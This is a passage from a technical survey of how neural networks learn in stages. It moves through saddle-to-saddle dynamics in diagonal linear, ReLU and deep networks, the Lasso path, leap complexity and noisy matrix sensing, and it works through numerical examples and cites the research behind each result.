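For α = 10⁻⁶, one unit of rescaled time is 13.8 units of ordinary time, so the jumps should come at roughly 69, 92 and 322.

Here the component learned early disappears from the later solution, whereas in the linear networks with overshooting outputs, the strong mode stayed in place while a weaker one corrected it. A test of whether the prediction increases with the first input would be positive only between times 5 and 6.67.

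The jumps also don't occur in order of how much each input helps. The first jump lowers the loss by 0.02 and the second by 0.108. The second input alone would lower the loss by 0.128 from its initial value, but it comes later because the loss at the origin is less steep in its direction.

Inputs can also switch off without a specially built dataset. Pesme and Flammarion saw a coefficient return to zero in a simulation with five training examples, each with seven independent Gaussian inputs, only two of which affected the target. In other simulations, several coefficients switched off at once.

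### When inputs only switch on

If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, the network doesn't switch off any input it has switched on. Pesme and Flammarion prove this for a target β* with r nonzero coefficients under two conditions. First, the inputs must satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that any 2r of them are almost uncorrelated and almost equal in size. Second, the nonzero coefficients must differ enough in size from each other and from zero. The network then learns the coefficients one at a time, from largest to smallest, and input i switches on at about τ = 1/|βᵢ*|.

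With exactly uncorrelated inputs and coefficients 3 and 1, the jumps come at times ⅓ and 1, as they do for modes of strength 3 and 1 in a two-layer linear network. But the theorem applies to these coefficients only if every relevant eigenvalue of XᵀX/n is within about 3 percent of 1, and even then it only guarantees that the second jump comes between about 0.7 and 2.

Inputs can also interact strongly without switching each other off. Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, gave an earlier proof of a complete path, for coefficients of the form βᵢ = uᵢ²/4, which can't be negative. They obey

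dβᵢ/dt = βᵢ(rᵢ − Σⱼ Mᵢⱼβⱼ),

where rᵢ measures how input i varies with the target and Mᵢⱼ how inputs i and j vary together. Ecologists know these as the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe interacting populations. A positive Mᵢⱼ between two inputs means competition, and a negative one means cooperation.

Berthier assumed that every rᵢ is positive and that no two inputs are positively correlated, so inputs do not compete. Coefficients then only grow, and active inputs stay active. Suppose, for example, that r = (1, 0.5), each input has strength Mᵢᵢ = 1, and M₁₂ = −0.5. With time in units of the logarithm of the inverse starting coefficient, the first input switches on at time 1. This raises the growth rate of the second from 0.5 to 1, so the second switches on at 1.5 instead of 2. The first coefficient then rises from 1 to 1.67.

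In Pesme and Flammarion's example, the growing weight on the second input drives the weight on the first to zero. Berthier's assumption excludes problems with more inputs than examples, where many solutions can fit the data perfectly and training determines which one the network reaches.

### The Lasso and compressed sensing

The Lasso is a standard regression method that minimizes L(β) + λ‖β‖₁. The penalty term sets some coefficients exactly to zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. Lowering λ gradually from a large value to zero gives a series of solutions called the Lasso path.

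A solution for penalty λ = 1/τ satisfies the same three conditions as the network, except that τ times the current negative gradient takes the place of s. The Lasso therefore depends only on the gradient at its current solution, while the network depends on every gradient since training began. This changes the path in two ways. The Lasso coefficients move continuously, whereas the network's jump, and the switching times can differ. In the two-input example with λ = 1/τ, the events are:

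| Event | Network, at τ | Lasso, at τ |
|---|---|---|
| First input switches on | 5 | 5 |
| Second input switches on | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| First input switches off | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| First input returns with a negative sign | 23.3 | 25 |

Averaging the network's coefficients over time brings the two paths closer. Since L is quadratic, its gradient is linear in β, so the accumulated gradient equals τ times the gradient at the average β so far. Berthier (2025) proved in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* that, in the limit of small starting weights, this average is a Lasso solution at every time if each Lasso coefficient multiplied by τ changes in only one direction. Without this condition, the average is only approximately optimal.

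In the example, the average first coefficient exactly matches the Lasso value of 0.05 at time 6.67. By 8.33, the Lasso value is zero, but the average is still 0.04 because it includes the period when the input was on. In Berthier's simulations with four inputs and three examples, the condition held in 76 percent of 1,000 random problems. In the cases he plotted, the Lasso objective at the average was within 4 percent of its best value.

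After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that Burger and co-authors had already published the algorithm in 2013 as the adaptive inverse scale space method. Burger's group had developed it for compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal with few nonzero components from a small number of measurements.

The underlying equation comes from Bregman iteration, which repeatedly solves a penalized fitting problem. Each round adds the remaining error to a running total that affects the next fit. *Ground States and Singular Vectors of Convex Variational Regularization Methods* (2012) describes how this procedure becomes a continuous flow when the rounds are very small. With the ℓ₁ norm as the penalty, the running total is s. Pesme and Flammarion added the proof that a neural network follows this flow, the limit on the number of steps, and the analysis of nearly uncorrelated inputs.

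### Why the steepest way out is not always the one taken

In a diagonal network, the direction of most negative curvature at a saddle corresponds to the unused input with the largest |gᵢ|, whose small weights grow fastest. The network leaves the origin along this direction. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics are often described as if the same were true at every saddle, but the network can leave later saddles along a different direction because the weights of some unused inputs have already grown more than others by the time it arrives.

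Suppose three inputs of equal size have initial growth rates 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The first switches on at time 1, when s = (1, 0.9, 0.5). If the first input is positively correlated with the second and negatively with the third, their rates might change to 0.5 and 0.8. The third input now grows faster than the second, but it needs another 0.63 time units to reach 1, while the second needs only 0.2, so the second switches on next. For α = 10⁻⁶, the second coefficient is about 0.03 when the first input switches on, and the third is only about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

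This is one form of the obstacle that Jacot and colleagues met beyond the first saddle of a deep linear network.

Pesme and Flammarion point out that always following the most negative curvature would reproduce orthogonal matching pursuit, an older method that repeatedly adds the input most correlated with the remaining error and then refits all the chosen coefficients. This method need not end at the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* confirms this on a diagonal network, where its greedy training procedure, which adds neurons one at a time, matched orthogonal matching pursuit and did not reach the smallest-norm solution.

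Kunin and colleagues avoid the problem by recording how much each unused unit has grown over the whole run. Their procedure alternates between letting unused units grow independently and fitting the active ones together. For diagonal networks, they prove that it gives the same saddles and jump times as Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm as α → 0.

### Finite weights, larger steps and momentum

With finite α, the final solution minimizes the hyperbolic entropy instead of the ℓ₁ norm. This favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients when α is small and solutions with many moderate coefficients when α is large. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025) uses methods from statistical physics to predict how training proceeds on large random problems.

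With fewer examples than inputs and a sparse target, smaller starting weights gave better predictions on new data but slowed the final approach to the solution. The derivation is partly heuristic, although simulations with 500 inputs matched it closely. The predicted test errors were also accurate on a gene expression dataset. The convergence speeds there did not match the predictions, but they still increased with α.

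Large training steps break the conservation law behind the mirror flow. If z is the step size times gᵢ, each step multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − z², so z = 0.5 removes a quarter of it. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) showed that training then ends as if each input had its own starting scale. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) explains that inputs with larger gradients end up with smaller effective scales. A smaller scale increases the penalty on a coefficient, so this effect can work against the relevant inputs and favor a solution with more nonzero coefficients.

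They also identify a second effect, the Drift, which favors a particular sign for each coefficient. It builds up while the gradient keeps its sign and largely cancels once the gradient changes sign at every step. Depending on its direction, it can restore the sparse solution or push training further from it. These results concern the final solution, so they don't show which saddles a network visits when trained with large steps.

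Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, has a similar effect. In *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks*, Papazov, Pesme and Flammarion (2024) found that the path depends on the step size γ and the momentum m only through γ/(1 − m)². Small values of this quantity help training reach sparse solutions, and raising m from 0 to 0.9 at a fixed step size makes it 100 times larger.

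### Deeper networks and pretrained weights

With two layers, doubling the starting weights of one input makes no difference in the limit, because it changes ln(1/α) by only a constant, but with three or more layers it matters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* that deep diagonal networks follow a modified version of the algorithm, which replaces 1 and −1 with separate thresholds for each input that depend on the relative sizes of the starting weights.

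In a three-layer network, an input whose weights all start twice as large needs only half the accumulated gradient to switch on, so it can switch on before an input with a steeper slope. The final solution minimizes a weighted ℓ₁ norm, so differences in initial weight size can also affect which perfect fit the network reaches. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves a related stage-by-stage result for transformers with diagonal weights, under stronger assumptions.

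A network can also start from coefficients learned on another task. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this case by keeping the pretrained coefficients fixed while the difference between uᵢ² and vᵢ² goes to zero. Each input with an inherited coefficient then starts with sᵢ at 1 or −1, according to the coefficient's sign, and every other input starts with sᵢ at zero. In the limit, the network keeps the signs of the inherited coefficients but not their sizes, because it immediately refits those coefficients to the new data.

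In the two-input example, suppose the network inherits a negative first coefficient, which is the correct sign. The new data at first favor a positive value, so the refit sets the coefficient to zero. The second input switches on at time 6.25, before s₁ reaches 1, and the network never visits (0.2, 0). It reaches the minimum at time 16.7, compared with 23.3 without pretraining. If the network instead inherits a positive first coefficient, it starts at (0.2, 0) and reaches the minimum at time 25.

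## Networks with nonlinear units learn a few neurons at a time

In a diagonal linear network, each unit is tied to one input, so only its size and sign can change. A neuron with many input weights also has a direction, which determines the inputs it responds to, and it can settle on that direction while its weights are still tiny. Learning in a two-layer ReLU network therefore tends to alternate between two phases. While the loss is on a plateau, the tiny neurons turn towards directions that correlate with the remaining error. Then one neuron, or a few pointing the same way, grows quickly and the loss drops.

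### Turning first, growing later

Let the network compute h(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), where wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j and aⱼ is its output weight. The loss is half the average squared error over n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Suppose each neuron starts balanced, with |aⱼ| equal to the length ‖wⱼ‖. Gradient flow then keeps it balanced and never changes the sign sⱼ of aⱼ. The remaining error affects neuron j through the vector

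Dⱼ = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ)) xᵢ,

where the sum covers only the examples that activate the neuron, those with wⱼ·xᵢ > 0. If w̄ⱼ is the direction of wⱼ, then

dw̄ⱼ/dt = sⱼ(Dⱼ − (w̄ⱼ·Dⱼ)w̄ⱼ), d ln‖wⱼ‖/dt = sⱼ(w̄ⱼ·Dⱼ).

The neuron turns towards Dⱼ if its output weight is positive and away from Dⱼ if it is negative. Neither rate depends on the neuron's size, so turning takes about as long from starting weights of 10⁻¹² as from 10⁻⁶. Growing to ordinary size takes time proportional to ln(1/α). With small enough starting weights, a neuron finishes turning long before it affects the output, and once it has turned, it grows at rate ‖Dⱼ‖.

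Dⱼ depends on the neuron's direction, which makes the analysis difficult. As the neuron turns, it starts responding to some examples and stops responding to others. Most complete results avoid this problem by restricting the data.

### Orthogonal training inputs

If the training inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, only example i can change a neuron's response to xᵢ. A neuron that starts inactive on an example stays inactive on it. If it starts active but its output weight has the opposite sign from the label, its response to that example shrinks to zero. Each neuron can therefore help fit only a fixed set of examples, those that activate it at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight.

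Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, used this setting to prove that training from small weights passes between saddles and reaches zero loss at a solution of minimal norm. They assume that one neuron has every positive example on its list and another has every negative one, so there are only two jumps, one for each sign. But with 32 positive examples, a random neuron has all of them on its list with probability 2⁻³³, so a network would typically need billions of neurons to meet this assumption.

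Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, removed this requirement. As for diagonal networks, they measure time in units of ln(1/α). Write the size of a neuron as α^(1−g), so that its growth g starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the neuron has an ordinary size. In the limit of vanishing α, training follows this algorithm:

1. Start with all neurons dormant, g = 0 for each, and all examples unfitted.
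2. Let each dormant neuron's g rise at the rate (1/n)·√(Σ yᵢ²), summing over the unfitted examples on its list.
3. When the first g reaches 1, activate that neuron. It jumps to the weights that exactly fit the unfitted examples on its list.
4. Mark those examples as fitted and go back to step 2. Stop when no dormant neuron has an unfitted example on its list.

Suppose examples 1 to 4 have labels 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively, and three neurons have positive output weights. Neuron A's list contains examples 1 and 2, B's contains 2 and 3, and C's contains 3 and 4.

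| Rescaled time | Active neurons | Predictions | Loss | Growth rates of dormant neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.80 | none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.75 | A 1.25, B 0.90, C 0.56 |
| 0.80 to 1.36 | A | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 0.625 | B 0.50, C 0.56 |
| 1.36 to 2.32 | A, B | (4, 3, 2, 0) | 0.125 | C 0.25 |
| from 2.32 | A, B, C | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | none left |

On the second plateau, C grows faster than B, but B activates first because it had reached g = 0.72 when A activated, while C had reached only 0.45. Growth on earlier plateaus also carries over in diagonal networks.

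In this setting, a neuron's weights stop moving once it has fitted its examples, and each later function is the earlier one plus a new neuron. The proof had to rule out the possibility that B's growth would spoil the fit A had found, since B initially responds to example 2 as well. Town and colleagues show that the dormant neurons quickly realign after each jump, so that B points almost entirely towards example 3 by the time it grows.

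They prove that gradient flow converges to this path as α → 0, uniformly over intervals of rescaled time away from the jumps. The theorem requires that the starting weights are balanced, that no neurons tie to be next, and that the lists are nonempty, all different, and together include every example. A neuron has a given example on its list with probability ¼, so m neurons all miss it with probability (¾)^m. Forty neurons cover 64 examples with probability above 99.9 percent, and in general a width of order ln n is enough to cover n examples. In a simulation with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the algorithm predicted.

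The final solution is close to the simplest one but usually not equal to it. In the example, half the sum of squared weights is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, while a single neuron active on all four examples would need only √30, about 5.5. Town and colleagues prove that for bounded labels, both this quantity and its smallest possible value grow as √n, so they differ by at most a constant factor. Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining labels of its sign, so successive neurons add √(n/2), √(n/4), √(n/8) and so on, which sum to a fixed multiple of √n.

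This is a complete saddle-to-saddle proof for an ordinary nonlinear unit, but it assumes orthogonal inputs, which is a severe restriction. There can't be more examples than input dimensions, and fitting one example can never help or harm the fit to another. When the inputs aren't orthogonal, a two-neuron network trained on noisy data can leave a nearly correct early solution for one that overfits.

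### Alternating Gradient Flows

For more general data, Kunin and colleagues turned the two-part cycle into a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of the loss drops. It applies to two-layer networks whose units give zero output for zero input. The utility of a dormant unit is the average, over the data, of its output times the remaining error. Let κ be the power with which utility grows when all the unit's weights are scaled up together. It is 2 for a ReLU unit, which multiplies an input weight by an output weight, and 3 for a unit that squares its input. Alternating Gradient Flows works as follows:

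1. Start with all units dormant.
2. Hold the remaining error fixed and let each dormant unit turn, independently of the others, in the direction that increases its utility at unit size. Add up κ times this utility over time.
3. Activate the first unit whose total reaches its threshold. For a unit of starting size r, the threshold is ln(1/r) if κ = 2 and (r^(−(κ−2)) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ > 2.
4. Train all the active units together until the loss stops falling. If one of them shrinks back to nearly zero, make it dormant again.
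5. Recompute the remaining error and go back to step 2, keeping the directions and sizes that the dormant units have reached. Stop when no dormant units remain or the loss is at a local minimum.

Depending on the data, an earlier solution can be lost in step 4, because the units already active keep training alongside the new one. This happens, for example, in the diagonal network that switches an input off.

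A network trained on modular addition keeps its earlier solution as it learns more. The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by p, as on a clock with p hours. Kunin and colleagues encoded each number as a rotated copy of a fixed list of p values and trained a network of squaring units to output the copy for the modular sum. Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The network learns these waves one frequency at a time, from strongest to weakest.

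The simulation used p = 20, 18 neurons and three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula predicts that the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, and finally to zero, and the simulated network followed this sequence closely. The utility of a neuron tuned to a wave grows with the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength multiplies the lower bound on the neuron's activation time by eight. Six neurons are enough to fit one wave as well as possible. Since waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, each group of neurons fits its own wave without changing the others, and every visited solution remains part of the next.

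The analysis of this task assumes that all neurons in a group activate together, which simplifies the one-at-a-time procedure. There is still no general proof that the procedure matches gradient flow outside diagonal linear networks.

### Neuron Pursuit

Alternating Gradient Flows follows a network whose neurons are all present from the start. The algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* instead builds a network by adding neurons, and it can do so at any depth:

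1. Start with one neuron in each hidden layer.
2. Search for the weights of fixed total size that make the network's output correlate best with the targets. Try several random starting points and keep the best result.
3. Scale these weights down to a tiny size and train the network until the loss stops falling.
4. Compute the remaining error. For each hidden layer, search for the input and output weights of a possible new neuron whose first small effect on the output correlates best with that error.
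5. Add the best neuron found in any layer, with tiny weights in the chosen direction, and train the whole network again. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for a set number of rounds.

The paper demonstrates this on a target with 20 inputs, each 1 or −1, of which only three matter:

f(x) = σ(σ(2x₁ + x₃) − σ(x₃ − x₂)), where σ is the ReLU function.

The algorithm received 500 examples. After the first round, the single chain of neurons put most of its weight on the first three inputs, but small weights on the other 17 made its predictions fluctuate around the target. In the second round, the algorithm added a neuron to the first hidden layer, and training drove the weights on the 17 irrelevant inputs to zero. The network then matched the target exactly. Training also changed the old neuron, so the second solution revised the first as well as adding to it.

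Step 4 does not track how much the dormant neurons grew on earlier plateaus, so the algorithm can depart from gradient flow, as it did on a diagonal network.

The accompanying theorem concerns saddles where some neurons are dead, meaning that all their input and output weights are zero. If training starts close enough to such a saddle, the network's weights stay near it while the dead neurons' weights remain small and converge in direction. The proof requires smooth units, such as a ReLU raised to the fourth power or higher, so it doesn't cover the ordinary ReLU.

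A simulation of the ReLU case used a three-layer network with ten neurons per hidden layer, only one of them active. Several dead neurons in the first layer grew together, but their weights were almost exactly proportional. The stable rank of their weight matrix (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them) was about 1.001, so the group acted as a single neuron. The neurons that had stayed small near this saddle remained small until the network reached the next one, though the paper does not prove this last observation.

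### The first escape of a deep ReLU network

Deep linear networks leave the origin with every layer close to rank one. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) asked how much of this holds for deep ReLU networks. Near the origin, the loss of an L-layer network is approximately a constant plus a term that scales as the Lth power of the weights. Training follows the negative gradient of this term. Along an escape direction, this negative gradient points straight outwards, so the weights grow without changing direction. The optimal escape direction is the one with the highest speed.

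They prove that in the optimal direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ exceeds every other by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). Deeper layers are therefore closer to rank one. ReLU also has less effect in those layers because few of its inputs are negative. The factor grows slowly with depth, doubling only when ℓ becomes 16 times larger.

The constant in front of it also matters. The proof bounds the share of a layer's squared singular values that lies outside the largest one by

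8z/(1 − z), with z = c/√ℓ,

where c depends on the data and grows as the escape speed falls. This bound is below 100 percent only for ℓ > 81c². For a small dataset of eight points on a circle, used in the same paper, an escape speed of ½ gives c ≈ 38, so the bound would say nothing about the first 115,000 layers. The theorem identifies a trend with depth and is far too weak to predict the rank in an ordinary network.

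The circle data also show that the fastest escape direction need not have exactly rank-one weights. The eight points are equally spaced and their labels alternate. In a three-layer network with rank-one weights, the hidden neurons together act like a single neuron that responds to one side of the circle. The best escape speed is then √2 − 1, about 0.41. A first layer of rank two can combine four neurons so that the network responds only to two opposite points, which raises the speed to ½. In simulations, wider networks found the faster direction more often.

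A six-layer network trained on handwritten digits behaved more simply than the theorem guarantees. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second became prominent towards the end of training. These spectra are consistent with the network adding to its first solution, but singular values alone aren't enough to tell whether the later function still contains the first.

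The dynamics after the first escape are still a matter of conjecture. Bantzis and colleagues expect wide networks to find the optimal direction, although in the worst case this might take exponentially many neurons. They also expect the nearly rank-one layers to stay that way until the next saddle. They propose that each step in the full sequence raises the bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate values the network's function can pass through. A network could then keep a few high-rank layers near its input while its other layers have rank one.

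They observed clearer plateaus with six layers than with four, and suggest that ReLU networks need both depth and small starting weights to learn in clean steps. Depth also changes how the escape time grows as α shrinks, though this relationship has been worked out mainly for smooth units.

### How many new inputs are needed at once

In all of these cases the wait depends on the size of the starting weights. It can also depend on how hard the next part of the target is to find. Suppose each input vector has d entries, independently 1 or −1, and the target uses only a few of them. Compare

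x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The network can find x₁ easily for both targets, because each target correlates with it directly. In the first target, each further term introduces one new input. In the second, the network has to find x₂, x₃ and x₄ together, because using only one or two of them doesn't improve the prediction.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call this number the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target introduces when the terms are ordered to make that maximum as small as possible. They conjecture that a fully connected network needs about d^(max(leap − 1, 1)) training steps, up to logarithmic factors, if each step uses one fresh example.

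| Target | Leap | Steps, up to constants and logarithms | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

Adding a simpler term can therefore make a harder one much quicker to learn. Adding x₁ makes the last target 100 times faster to learn, and adding x₁x₂ instead makes it 10,000 times faster.

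The exponent comes from the small size of a neuron's initial weight on each input, about 1/√d. When k inputs are missing, the signal for any one of them is proportional to the product of the weights on the other k − 1. For k = 3, this is a product of two weights, so the signal starts at about 1/d. A weight that grows at a rate equal to its own square takes time of about √d to grow from 1/√d to an ordinary size. Because single examples are noisy, the proof uses a step size of about d^(−3/2), so this time corresponds to about d² steps.

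In one simulation with d = 100, the target was a sum of terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14, each containing the previous one as a factor. The network learned them in that order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, and the loss plateaued before each drop. The terms are uncorrelated, so learning a later one doesn't change the best coefficient of an earlier one, and the earlier function remains part of the sum.

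Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with smooth units. They modified the training to limit the size of the input weights and to train the output weights only after the input weights. The proof therefore covers the order in which neurons pick up inputs, but unlike in the simulation, the network doesn't compute the intermediate functions during training. To prove the waiting time at each step, they also had to vary the learning rate and assume that the leaps increase.

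The leap applies to targets that depend on a small, fixed number of inputs. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, instead studied a network that learns to imitate another of the same size, where the number of neurons grows in proportion to the input dimension. The learning network starts from ordinary random weights, and its loss first falls in two stages as its neurons collectively learn the linear and quadratic parts of the target. During these stages, none of its neurons resembles any neuron in the network it imitates.

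Much later, a sizable fraction of the neurons align with individual counterparts at about the same time. For ReLU units, the time this takes grows roughly as k⁴/(ln k)². The linear and quadratic parts learned earlier reduce the noise in the gradient and speed up this last stage. An early solution can therefore help later learning even as the neurons that compute it rearrange, and plateaus can occur without neurons activating a few at a time.

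### Tanh units and biases

Small starting weights often make several neurons grow together. Suppose two neurons point the same way and start at sizes 0.001 and 0.002. With κ = 2, they grow at the same exponential rate, so the second stays twice as large as the first and both reach a noticeable size at nearly the same time. In a ReLU network, they still count as one neuron because their weights stay proportional.

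Tanh units lose this property as they grow, which is why Zhang and colleagues doubt that tanh networks show the full sequence of saddles. The slope of tanh is 0.79 at an input of 0.5 but only 0.42 at an input of 1, so the larger of two neurons receives a smaller gradient relative to its size. The slopes also vary from example to example, which turns the two neurons in different directions. A tanh network therefore does not necessarily reach a one-neuron solution, even though its weights are nearly rank-one when it leaves the origin. If it does not reach one, there is no earlier function for the next stage to keep or lose.

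Fukumizu and Amari built lines of critical points by splitting a neuron into two copies. Biases, constants added to each neuron's input, affect these lines. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) call a stretch of local minima on such a line a plateau saddle. They trained networks of one to five hidden neurons without biases to fit a surface over two inputs. Between 10 and 30 percent of the runs ended on a plateau saddle, with at least two neurons sharing input weights. These networks kept computing the function of a network with fewer neurons, because gradient flow that converges to such a point doesn't leave it.

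Adding biases to the networks removed almost all the plateau saddles but left the lines of ordinary saddles. Saddles with dead ReLU neurons also remain, because a neuron whose bias and input weights are all zero still outputs zero. Biases therefore remove most of the places where duplicated neurons can trap training, but they don't rule out saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Martinelli and colleagues found another kind of flat region in networks with biases and smooth units. Two neurons' input weights become nearly equal while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The large output weights multiply the tiny difference between the neurons' outputs, so the pair approximates a derivative of a single unit's output, which neither neuron could compute alone. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the network appears to have settled in a flat minimum. A network with a nearly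 flat loss curve can therefore be far from any saddle and still be learning a new function.

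## With noisy data, a near-correct solution gives way to overfitting

When the training data are exact, a network often ends at the true solution after visiting rougher versions of it. When the data are noisy, an earlier solution can be more accurate than the final one. If the signal is stronger than the noise, the network learns the signal first and comes close to the true solution while its training loss is still above the minimum. It then lowers the loss further by fitting the noise, which makes it less accurate.

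### Signal first, noise later

Suppose a two-layer linear network has to learn a matrix with a single mode of strength 3. Noise in the data adds two false modes, of strengths 0.5 and 0.3, perpendicular to the true mode and to each other. The network's learned strength for each mode, a, starts at 10⁻⁶ and follows the two-layer growth equation, da/dt = 2a(s − a), where s is the mode's strength in the data. The true mode reaches half its final strength at time 2.5, and the noise modes reach half of theirs at 13.1 and 21.0.

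| Time | Signal mode | Noise modes | Training loss | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 4.67 | 9.00 |
| 4.4 | 3.00 | 0.00008 and 0.00001 | 0.17 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.02 and 0.0004 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
| 17 | 3.00 | 0.49 and 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The squared error against the truth is (3 − a₁)² + a₂² + a₃², where a₁ is the signal mode and a₂ and a₃ are the noise modes. It stays below 0.01 from time 3.0 to 11.7, then climbs to about 0.25 as the network fits the first noise mode and to 0.34 as it fits the second. The signal mode stays at 3 during this climb, so the network becomes less accurate only because it adds noise to the near-correct solution.

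A single-layer network has no such accurate period because it learns the noise together with the signal. Its lowest squared error on this problem is 0.33, barely below its final error of 0.34.

Smaller starting weights keep the network accurate for longer but do not change its final error. With a starting strength of 10⁻¹², the two-layer network's error stays below 0.01 from time 5.3 to 25.6 but still ends at 0.34.

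Real noise is rarely perpendicular to the signal, so the rank-one solution usually contains some of it. If the true matrix is ((3, 0), (0, 0)) and the noisy one is ((3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5)), the best rank-one fit to the noisy matrix is about ((3.00, 0.12), (0.12, 0.005)). This fit is still far better than the final solution, with a squared error against the truth of 0.03, compared with 0.27 for the noisy matrix itself.

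*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) describes the same order of events in deep linear networks that learn a noisy low-rank target. For a rank-three target, training and test errors both drop several times early in training as the network learns the true modes. The paper also finds that noise modes can "stow away" on strong signal modes once the network has learned them, so signal and noise separate less cleanly than in the example.

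### Matrix sensing without noise

Matrix sensing is the problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, with known weights. Let X be an unknown symmetric n × n matrix of rank r with no negative eigenvalues. Gradient descent fits UUᵀ to m measurements of X, where U has k columns. If k is large and m is small, many matrices fit the measurements perfectly.

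The proofs assume a matrix version of the restricted isometry property. For every low-rank matrix Z, the average squared measurement must be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of Z's squared entries. Measurements with random Gaussian weights satisfy this with high probability if m is at least on the order of nr/δ². Observing individual entries does not satisfy it, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved would give measurements of zero. These theorems therefore don't cover filling in missing entries.

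Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, proved that gradient descent from small random weights comes close to X, however many columns U has. While U is tiny, each step multiplies it by nearly the same matrix, which turns its columns towards the main directions of X. The signal then grows exponentially, and finally the fit becomes more precise. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to α^(21/16), where α is the scale of the starting weights, so making α ten times smaller reduces the bound about 20-fold. The number of steps grows only as ln(1/α).

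In one simulation, X was a 200 × 200 matrix of rank five, U had 180 columns, and there were 10,000 measurements for 20,100 free entries. With α = 0.001, the training and test errors both fell throughout 400,000 steps, quickly at first and then slowly. With α = 0.5, the training error fell to machine precision, but the test error barely changed. All five singular values of X were equal, so no separate steps were visible.

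Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent visits the intermediate solutions when the singular values differ. As α → 0, it comes arbitrarily close to the best fit of rank one, then of rank two, and so on up to X itself. This extends the proof of the full sequence from fully observed matrices to limited measurements. Each fit is nearly the sum of X's strongest components, so each new fit is nearly the previous one plus the next strongest component.

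The proof requires δ to be below 10⁻¹². For Gaussian measurements, the usual estimate of the number needed, nr/δ², would then exceed 10²⁴, far more than the number of entries in the matrix. In simulations, 1,000 measurements of a rank-five 50 × 50 matrix, which has 1,275 free entries, were enough for gradient descent from small weights to spend a long time near the rank-one solution before moving on to rank two.

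Without noise, the last solution in the sequence is the true one, up to an error that shrinks with α, so stopping earlier would only make the result worse. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (2017) states that early stopping is unnecessary if the starting weights are small enough. Its error bounds hold for a number of steps proportional to 1/√α, so if α is 100 times smaller, they hold for ten times as many steps.

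### Matrix sensing with noise

*A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) adds random noise of variance σ² to each measurement. It proves that gradient descent from small weights at some step reaches a total squared error of order σ²nr/m, times a factor that depends on how much the singular values of X differ. Apart from that factor, no method can guarantee a much smaller error.

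This bound depends on the true rank r, not the number of columns k. A rank-r matrix has roughly nr free parameters, so it can fit only a limited part of the noise, while a matrix with extra columns can fit more. *On the computational and statistical complexity of over-parameterized matrix sensing* (2021) finds that gradient descent converges to an error that scales with k instead of r. For a rank-one matrix and 50 columns, replacing r with k increases the error by a factor of 50.

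Ding and colleagues' theorem guarantees a near-correct solution at one point in training but does not cover what happens afterward. In their simulation, the training loss kept falling while the error against the true matrix reached a minimum and then rose.

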